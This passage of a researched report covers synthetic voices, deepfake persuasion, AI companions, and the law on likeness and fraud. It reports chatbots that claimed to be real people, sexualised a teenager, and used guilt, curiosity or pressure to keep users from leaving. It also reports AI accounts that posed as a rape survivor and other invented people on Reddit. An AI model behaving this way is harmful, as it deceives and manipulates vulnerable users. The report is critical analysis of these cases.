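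Listeners rated the generic voices as more trustworthy than real voices, even though the generic ones were the easiest to recognise as synthetic. They also found both kinds of synthetic voice more dominant than the real ones, which could help a caller who is pretending to be a police officer.

None of these listeners knew the speakers, and trust seems to work differently when listeners do know them. Lavan and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which people rated clones of strangers' voices as warmer and more competent than recordings of the same strangers. For familiar voices, including the listeners' own, the ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled the original. The maker of an invented voice can therefore make it as pleasant as they like without having to match a voice the listener knows.

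Visible flaws may reduce trust in a video only slightly. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) describes three studies of how distortions and deepfake flaws affect a video's credibility. In the third, deepfake visuals and deepfake narration significantly lowered credibility only when combined, and the effect was small.

When the person shown is well known, audiences also judge the message by what they already think of that person. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people in Sudan responded to a deepfake and, in a separate case, to a genuine recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol. In July 2023 Ardol claimed that AI had produced the recording, but investigators established that it was authentic. People who replied to Ardol often distrusted the claim for reasons unrelated to sound quality. One told Ardol that "your true nature has been known for a long time". The two cases involved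 different people, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either the technology or the speaker. But no one could have said that about an invented politician, who has no past for the public to remember.

All these studies measure first impressions or opinions, not behavior. A speaker's rating of 58 out of 100 for reading a sentence about rainbows doesn't predict whether someone would wire that speaker money.

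### Changing people's minds

In persuasion experiments, researchers usually make a deepfake of a politician to measure its effect on the politician's reputation, whereas they usually invent a speaker to test whether the speaker's argument persuades people.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger reported one of the largest early experiments of the first type in a paper that first circulated in 2021. Some of their roughly 5,700 American participants watched a deepfake video of a made-up scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, while others heard the same scandal in an audio recording or read it in a headline. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the audio and text were about as convincing. In a separate task, participants tried to tell real political videos from deepfakes. Party loyalty made a large difference to how they judged the real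 videos, but not the deepfakes. People may be more inclined to dismiss a real embarrassing recording of a politician they support than to accept a fake one of an opponent.

In the Netherlands, Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) made a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic politician appeared to joke about the crucifixion, and tested it on 278 people. Those who saw it thought less of the politician, but their opinion of the party hardly changed. Both experiments are old, and newer deepfakes look much better. But a headline worked about as well as a video in the American experiment, so better video might not persuade many more people.

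These results have no equivalent for invented speakers, who have no reputation to damage. But an invented speaker can still make an argument, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. That finding covers only the content, not how much a false biography would add.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion outside the laboratory by running AI-controlled accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, so the researchers could use deltas to measure how persuasive the comments were. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that AI had written them.

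Many of the comments were written as if by invented people. One account posed as a male survivor of rape, another as a counsellor who worked with abuse victims, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second language model guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the reply could be tailored to them. According to an unpublished draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

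That figure is weak evidence about the effect of invented identities. The researchers didn't post the same arguments with and without the false biographies, so they can't tell how much of the persuasion came from the claim to be a survivor and how much from a clear, patient and well-organised reply. The human rate is also easy to beat, because it includes hurried comments from people who may have cared more about having their say than about winning a delta. The figure can't be compared with the results for deepfakes either, because a delta shows that someone reconsidered an opinion they had offered for debate, while the Dutch experiment measured how much people liked a politician.

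The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and made it public in April 2025. They objected that the users had never agreed to take part and that the forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some users had discussed painful subjects with an invented "survivor". The researchers had also profiled people from their old posts and falsely told the language model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on old discussions from the same forum without posting anything there.

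The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that the danger of AI persuasion justified the test. They also argued that people who knew about the AI would have behaved differently. This is a real problem, because participants in nearly all the experiments on faces and voices knew that some of the material was fake, and were probably more suspicious than they would be at home. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why one of the invented people had to be a rape victim. An invented person with an ordinary job could have made most of the same arguments.

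A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, so the most realistic test of invented speakers has never been peer reviewed.

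## What harm can an AI companion do when its user knows it is invented?

People who download an AI companion usually know it is software, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, who didn't know that the "survivor" arguing with them was. Companies advertise the companion as AI, and many users choose the character's name and personality themselves. If the character is fictional, it doesn't depict a real person. Any harm must then come from something other than false identity, such as dependence, sexual or self-harm content, or pressure to keep talking.

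*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults surveyed before a trial said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these users had turned to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and few had used a product designed for companionship.

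### How a companion keeps someone talking

Suppose Leo quarrels with his sister and tells a companion called Mara about it at two in the morning. Mara replies within seconds, while his friends are asleep. The reply probably takes his side, because the model has only his version of events and developers train models partly on ratings from users, who tend to like agreement. The software saves notes, so the next evening Mara asks how things are with his sister. If the developer has made her affectionate, she may add that she missed him.

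Leo can enjoy reading that Mara missed him even though he knows nobody did, just as people enjoy a love story. None of these replies necessarily harms him. But a friend would sometimes have been busy or thought his sister had a point, and Leo may find Mara easier to talk to than anyone who might disagree with him.

Kirk and colleagues tested how much the friendly behaviour matters by adjusting it inside a model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, a "steering vector", that made the model more inclined to seek a relationship, through jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They then added the vector in different doses:

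new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model was warmest at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. Each participant talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and that gap widened during the month. Of all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 given a warm version and personal topics instead of a cold version and politics. The study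 identified these patterns from questionnaire answers and did not diagnose addiction.

More warmth did not always produce more attachment. The strongest response came at about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Participants easily noticed when the model could draw on their earlier conversations, but this memory had little effect on most outcomes. A month of short chats may be too brief for memory to matter, and the warm versions seemed more personal even without it.

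Companies have a financial reason to prolong conversations, since most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

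On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a farewell used guilt, curiosity, pressure or something similar to delay the user's departure. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. Software wrote the user's side of every conversation, although the paper's abstract calls the 1,200 farewells "real". The audit can't show that anyone at the companies designed these replies. On three of the apps the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these replies may have come from a character's description or from the romantic fiction in a model's training text.

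The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults, who had been told they would talk to an AI companion. After 15 minutes, each participant sent a farewell and received one of six replies. Participants could leave at once.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
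| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A claim to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint worked by making people curious, while the others worked partly by making them angry enough to reply. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of them. Many people answered politely even while repeating that they wanted to go. They knew that Jessie, the companion, was software, but they still treated the goodbye as a social occasion.

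The largest effect was less than a minute and a half of extra conversation, in a single session with paid participants who were new to the companion. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that judges its product by session length would therefore see a benefit that might disappear if it counted how many customers stayed for a year.

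### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to characters that other users have created. He talked most to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The service displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the service's developer, along with the company's two founders and Google.

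Garcia alleged that her son became emotionally dependent on the character, that it engaged him in sexualised conversations, and that its last messages urged him to "come home" to it. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), her lawyers said that the service had few if any ways to protect him or to alert an adult to the content of the conversations. They also said that it misleadingly presented its chatbots as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist.

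In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to KEYT. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability.

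No jury weighed the evidence about what caused Setzer's death, and the cause would have been hard to decide because he had been struggling with his mental health. The case does show how little a reminder that a character isn't real can do about the harm Garcia described. A boy can know that Daenerys is fictional and still tell her things he tells nobody else. If he then writes about suicide, he needs a response that takes him seriously and gets him help from a person, whether or not he remembers that he is talking to an AI. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

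### "Big sis Billie"

In 2023 Meta introduced a chatbot called Billie with the face of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner. According to The Independent's *Meta unveils ‘creepy’ AI chatbot that looks exactly like Kendall Jenner*, Jenner was reportedly paid for her permission. Meta compared its celebrity chatbots to actors playing roles, but Fortune (2023) reported concern that younger users might not grasp the distinction. Meta later withdrew the celebrity versions but kept a variant called "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger, so Billie began as a mix of real and invented person and became more invented over time.

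Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes how a chatbot exchanged romantic messages with Thongbue Wongbandue, a New Jersey man with cognitive impairment. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to an apartment in New York and gave him an address. In March 2025 he set out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, fell, and died three days later from his injuries.

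Wongbandue's family gave Reuters the transcripts, so the evidence that the chatbot claimed to be real, unlike the evidence in Garcia's lawsuit, does not rest on a disputed complaint. But no court has examined whether Meta was legally responsible for the fall. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real, according to RNZ (2025), which republished the investigation. Meta did deny that the chatbot was Jenner or claimed to be her.

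That reply deals with impersonation, but Wongbandue had been misled into thinking he was going to meet Billie herself. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen, and later ones contradicted it. A user may therefore know one evening that a companion is invented and believe the next that it is real, particularly if he is ill and the companion keeps telling him so. Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, told Reuters she could understand a company trying to get a user's attention, "but for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane".

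### Loneliness and well-being

Lawsuits and news investigations collect the worst outcomes, so they can't show what happens to most users. Research trials are better suited to that, although they usually exclude or protect the people at greatest risk.

The best evidence of benefit is that people feel less lonely immediately after talking to an AI companion. In a 2024 experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 314 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. On average, their loneliness fell from about 37 before a session to 31 after it, on a 100-point scale. In a smaller test by the same team, talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, while watching YouTube made no significant difference. The researchers attribute much of the relief to feeling heard.

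The six-point drop may overstate the companion's lasting effect on loneliness. Loneliness also fell over the week in a comparison group that only answered a daily questionnaire. Each session gave people 15 minutes of conversation, so a reading taken at the end probably measures the effect at its strongest.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the comparison slightly favoured the humans, because the paired students had met briefly beforehand. A fellow student can also become a friend on campus. That is a good reason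 to prefer one to a chatbot, but it means the trial tested more than conversation.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their dealings with family and friends more, but those who already wanted more company were also more likely to see it as humanlike.

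OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a larger trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and discussed personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. According to the revised abstract, none of these assigned differences significantly affected loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures.

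That last result doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use and lonelier participants may simply have talked more. Every participant also had a chatbot, so the trial could not compare a month with one to a month without.

Kirk and colleagues' trial has a similar limit, since it mainly compared warm AI with cold AI. After four weeks the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which is precise enough to rule out all but a very small effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) Talking about personal matters left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than talking about politics. A comparison with another group, who had used the AI only once, suggested that the political talk had helped slightly and the personal talk had had no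 effect, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between that group and the main trial.

The largest experiment did include a comparison group, who carried on as usual. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365, about half of them in the comparison group. The people who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group, and ate more dinners alone.

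This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can cause harm, because participants were randomly assigned to have them. People are also less likely to misjudge how often they eat dinner alone than how they feel. But an experiment of that size can detect very small changes. It also tested the effect of being told to have personal conversations every day, which some participants would never have chosen to do and may have found a chore. Most of the tools were probably general assistants, not characters designed to be a friend.

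Two studies followed people for a year. In one of them, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries answered repeated surveys. Increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in emotional isolation, measured with one question. On a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and one of them told 404 Media that the effects on isolation were small in both directions.

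Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. Through this continued use, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start would be expected to score 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey also spent less time with people in person. The researchers write that this mainly explained the link with lower well-being, but by their own estimates it accounted for only about a quarter.

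Less time with people fits the French dinners, but the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show whether chatting kept people at home or being at home led them to chat. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not return for that survey, and they may include people who had been badly harmed or who had got what they needed and left.

Averages this close to zero can hide large gains for some people and large losses for others. Every Replika user questioned for *Digital Companionship* (2025) described mental health benefits, often relief from loneliness or anxiety, and one said the companion had given them the confidence to go out and talk to people. About a third of users across the two services in that study also described harm, including shame and distress. The study relied on current users' own accounts, so it probably missed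 people who had tried a companion and found it useless. According to Osmonbekov, a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot reported a decline in loneliness. Housebound people have less time with friends to give up than students do.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which lower well-being was associated with having a small social network and seeking emotional support from a companion. This was a correlation too, but it suggests that loneliness alone does not make someone a good candidate for a companion. Many users have only the app, without a programme like the one that supported the older New Yorkers.

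Users can also be hurt when a companion changes or disappears. When Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, users described something like grief, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign of deep emotional bonds. These users had known all along that their partner was invented, and they lost the relationship because a company altered its software. Sudden withdrawal can therefore be harmful even when it is done for safety. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the harm is likely to vary with the user and with how the company handles the change.

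### Companions that copy the living and the dead

A companion that copies a real person can cause all of these harms to its user and other harms to the person it copies. In August 2025, two weeks after its report on Billie, Reuters found flirtatious chatbots on Meta's services that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. In tests, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real stars and made sexual advances. Meta removed about a dozen.

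Swift could not have known what these chatbots were saying in her name, because the conversations were private. A companion can give each of ten thousand users a different account of her feelings, and each may remember it as something intimate. Most will understand that it was a game. A user who doesn't may go looking for her, as Wongbandue went looking for Billie, and could find her, because Swift is a real person with a home address. A label would help with that danger, but it would not help with the sexual use of her likeness, just as it does not with fake intimate pictures.

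When a chatbot impersonates someone who has died, the harm falls on relatives. Jennifer Ann Crecente was murdered in 2006, during her last year of high school. In October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, discovered that someone had used her name and yearbook photograph for a chatbot on Character.AI. The company deleted it after the family complained. Drew Crecente had not talked to the chatbot and knew it was not his daughter. He was hurt because a stranger had turned her into a character, and because he had to find the chatbot and have it removed himself.

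Megan Garcia had a similar experience during her lawsuit. In March 2025 her lawyers said they had found chatbots on Character.AI that used her dead son's picture and imitated his personality. She then had two separate complaints about the service, one over an invented character her son had talked to and the other over public chatbots that impersonated him.

Some relatives make such copies themselves. A widow might give a chatbot her husband's old messages to hear his turns of phrase again. She knows that he is dead, and the conversations may comfort her. But their daughter may find it unbearable that the chatbot comments on her new boyfriend as if it were her father. The husband may never have agreed to this use of his private messages, and even if he did, his daughter may still mind. If the company closes or raises its price, the widow may also feel that she is losing him a second time.

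### What companion laws require

Several American states have passed laws specifically on AI companions. All of these laws require some notice that the companion is not human, and most of the other duties they impose concern suicide and children.

| Law | In force | Notice | Other main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | At the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
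| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | When a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion human; for known minors, also a reminder every three hours to take a break | A published suicide and self-harm protocol; limits on sexual material for known minors; annual reports from July 2027 | Injured people may sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | A suicide and self-harm protocol; for minors, no sexually explicit content and no manipulative techniques to prolong the relationship | State consumer protection law, including private lawsuits |

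Oregon has passed a similar law, SB 1546, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows private lawsuits.

How much of this applies to people who confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT depends on the legal definitions. New York's law covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, and excludes customer-service bots and some video-game characters. A general assistant with memory could arguably meet either definition, even if its maker doesn't call it a companion.

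Setzer's case suggests that the crisis protocols matter more than the notices. He had already seen a reminder that the characters were made up, so repeating it every three hours would have added nothing, whereas a referral to a crisis line when he wrote about suicide would have given him new information. Telling a parent would have been a stronger measure, but none of the three American laws generally requires it.

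The wording of the notice rule matters for someone like Wongbandue. California's ordinary duty applies only if a reasonable person would be misled, and a company could argue that a reasonable person would have recognised Billie as a chatbot. New York requires the notice either way. But one sentence every three hours can get lost among the dozens of messages in between, and a rule against telling users that the companion is a real woman would have addressed the problem more directly.

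Washington's law comes closest to regulating the manipulative farewells. It bars simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to leave. Adults get no such protection, although the people who stayed to argue with Jessie were adults, with an average age of 42. California's legislators considered a duty to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but removed it before passing SB 243.

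China regulates the design of companions more broadly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. The draft required providers to tell users they were talking to AI, to remind them after two hours of continuous use, and to let them leave without obstruction. It barred providers from designing services to replace human contact or encourage dependence, and required a human to take over if a user clearly spoke of suicide. It also barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and prohibit offering virtual partners or relatives to minors.

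The Chinese approach addresses more of the mechanism, but it is harder to apply consistently. An inspector can check whether a reminder appeared after two hours, but needs judgment to decide whether a company meant its companion to replace human contact or just to be pleasant to talk to. A regulator with broad powers over speech may use that discretion for other purposes.

Authorities have also acted against companion companies under older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. As part of an inquiry, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companions used by children, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging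 that it had endangered children.

None of the three American companion laws in the table requires a company to find out whether a companion copies a real person. A chatbot with Jennifer Crecente's name and photograph could display every notice on time, refer users in distress to a crisis line and comply in full, so her father would have to rely on other laws.

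## Who can be held liable when the person shown is real, and when nobody is?

The other laws that might have helped Drew Crecente also have gaps. In the United States, as in England, nobody can sue for defamation on behalf of someone who has died. Texas, where Jennifer lived, protects names and likenesses for 50 years after death, but only if they have commercial value, and her high-school yearbook photograph probably had none. When a persona depicts no real person, these laws don't apply, and any liability has to come from what the deception did to its audience.

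### What a real person has to prove

A depicted person who wants to sue usually has four kinds of claim to consider.

| Claim | What the person must show | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact, about an identifiable person, that reached others and harmed that person's reputation | Opinions and obvious jokes don't count; American public figures must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk |
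| Right of publicity | Use of the person's name, face or voice without consent, usually for commercial gain | News, commentary and art are largely exempt, and the rules differ between states |
| False endorsement | A commercial use likely to make people think the person approves of a product | It rarely helps if nobody is selling anything |
| Privacy or data protection | In many American states, a highly offensive false impression given to the public; in the EU, use of personal data without a legal basis | EU data law covers only living people who are identifiable |

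A defamation claimant must show that reasonable people would have taken the statement to be about the claimant, even if it did not name them. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned an award to an Alabama city commissioner partly because the advertisement he complained about criticised the police without referring to him. Nobody can defame Oliver Taylor, the invented student, because he has no reputation to lose. But the article under his name called two real people terrorist sympathisers, and his nonexistence would not have stopped them from suing whoever published it.

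A cloned voice can also be defamatory, because it implies that the person whose voice was cloned said the words. In January 2024 people near Baltimore shared a recording in which Eric Eiswert, a high-school principal, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made it with AI. Darien faced several charges, and in 2025 he accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations and got four months in jail. That offence does not require impersonating anyone and would also cover a bomb hoax.

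The right of publicity covers imitation as well as copying. After Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford advertisement, the company's agency hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue, although the advertisement used neither her name nor her picture. In 1992 the same court let Vanna White, a game-show hostess, sue over a Samsung advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown stood beside a copy of her show's letter board. A company therefore can't avoid a celebrity's claim just by giving a chatbot character a different name. But millions of people knew Midler's distinctive voice, and a court might treat the voice of someone who isn't famous differently.

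Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were little-known voice actors. According to their lawsuit, anonymous clients on a freelance website paid them for recordings, and they later discovered that a company called Lovo was selling clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their false-endorsement claims because customers wanted the voices for their sound, not as endorsements. He allowed their claims under New York's likeness and consumer-protection laws and for breach of contract, even though the clones had invented names.

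Under European data protection law, the man whose holiday pictures a swindler used for "James, an engineer" can also demand that a platform delete them, because they are his personal data even under a false name. If an image generator had produced James's face and it resembled nobody in particular, no one could make that demand.

### New rights over faces and voices

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law on 19 May 2025, deals only with intimate images. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, note that its criminal ban covers both authentic and synthetic pictures. A synthetic picture counts if it shows an identifiable person and a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one. Someone who publishes such a picture faces up to two years in prison if it shows an adult, or up to three if it shows a minor.

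Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to give people a way to request removal. According to the FTC (2026), which enforces this requirement, a platform must take down the image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Act does not let the person in the picture sue for damages, and it gives nobody a right to have an image of an invented adult removed.

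Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers ordinary speech as well as singing. It added voices to the names and likenesses that state law already protected. It defines a voice as a sound readily attributable to a particular individual, whether real or simulated. Anyone who distributes a copy of a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can be liable. A company can also be liable if it supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's likenesses or voices without permission. That provision would probably not cover a general chatbot, because impersonation is only one of its many uses.

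The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes this as a new intellectual property right for every individual, with liability for anyone who produces or distributes an unauthorised digital replica. Platforms would be liable only if they knew that the depicted person had not authorised the replica, according to Piracy Monitor. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, but it still needed votes in the full Senate and the House of Representatives. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Republican committee members Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, while Democrat Alex Padilla noted the burden on platforms.

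Denmark wants to put a comparable right in its copyright law. Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, presented a bill to parliament on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) ("Culture minister wants to ban sharing AI copies of people"). The bill would require consent to share realistic imitations of someone's appearance or voice, and would give artists extra protection for their performances. An earlier draft, meant to take effect in July 2026, extended the protection to 50 years after death (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). That draft did not require the likeness to have commercial value, so a father in Crecente's position would have had a much better claim under it than in Texas.

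The Danish approach relies on removal more than punishment. Under the political agreement behind the bill, the new rule would not impose fines or prison on people who share a deepfake, but authorities could fine platforms that failed to remove it, according to Stoneslaw. Victims could seek compensation under ordinary civil law.

Satire would remain legal unless it amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or interests. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", and a member of Denmark's parliament raised the same concern with the minister. Stampe told reporters that the courts would have to draw the line and that this would be difficult. Someone had used a photograph from her profile to make a video in which she appeared to speak. She said the video may have had a satire notice at the end, but she still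 found it a serious intrusion.

*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), by the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, describes a French offence that covers AI-generated images or speech of a person who has not consented, if the artificial origin is neither obvious nor stated. A clear label would therefore be a defence in France, but Denmark's proposal would still require the person's consent.

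Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights*, consider the Danish proposal well intentioned but fundamentally flawed. Copyright normally protects something a person has made, and people don't make their own faces. Owners can also normally sell their copyright, so a young actor who signed a bad contract could lose control of their own likeness. These are good reasons to put the right in a different law, but they do not show that people shouldn't have it. Cyprus adopted a similar right within its copyright law in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

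### Deception without a copied person

Fraud law applies whether or not the person shown is real. If a scammer posing as Daniel, Anna's invented suitor, persuades her by email to send $5,000 for an operation, the scammer has committed wire fraud under US law, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deceit over electronic communications. Prosecutors must prove that the scammer lied and intended to get her money.

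In the United States, using another person's identification during certain crimes is aggravated identity theft, which adds two years to a prison sentence. Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican steelworker in Illinois, first got a job with a false name and identity numbers that belonged to nobody. Six years later he gave his employer his real name with numbers that belonged to other people. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew the numbers were someone else's. The extra two years therefore don't apply to a swindler who believes he has invented an identity, even if its details turn out to belong to a real person.

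Fraud law fits the Ervin Hoskins case badly. If his operators had accepted a fee from an editor, they would have obtained money under a false identity. But his readers lost no money or other property by being misled about a columnist's nationality.

Consumer protection law covers more, because a regulator can act against a deceptive business practice before working out what each customer lost. In 2016 the company behind Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and several states. They alleged, among other things, that the site used fake profiles of women to attract men who would pay to reply. The Chinese studio that ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps could face the same complaint if it sold subscriptions to Americans, but an American regulator would have trouble collecting any money.

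The FTC also has a rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, that expressly covers reviewers who do not exist. A business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents that the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. It also may not buy one if it knew or should have known that the review was false. The rule applies equally whether a restaurant owner types reviews from 50 invented diners himself or has a chatbot write them.

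The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, has a different gap. It prohibits falsely posing as a government agency or a business, or as one of their officers, so it would cover the deepfake finance chief in the Arup call if the fraud fell within American jurisdiction. It does not cover posing as a private individual, such as Deborah Del Mastro's daughter. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding individuals, along with liability for firms that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, customers will use for illegal impersonation. Without that change, the FTC has a specific rule against restaurant reviews by invented customers but none against impersonating someone's daughter to get a ransom. The fake kidnapping is still a crime, but the FTC lacks an easier way to seek penalties and refunds.

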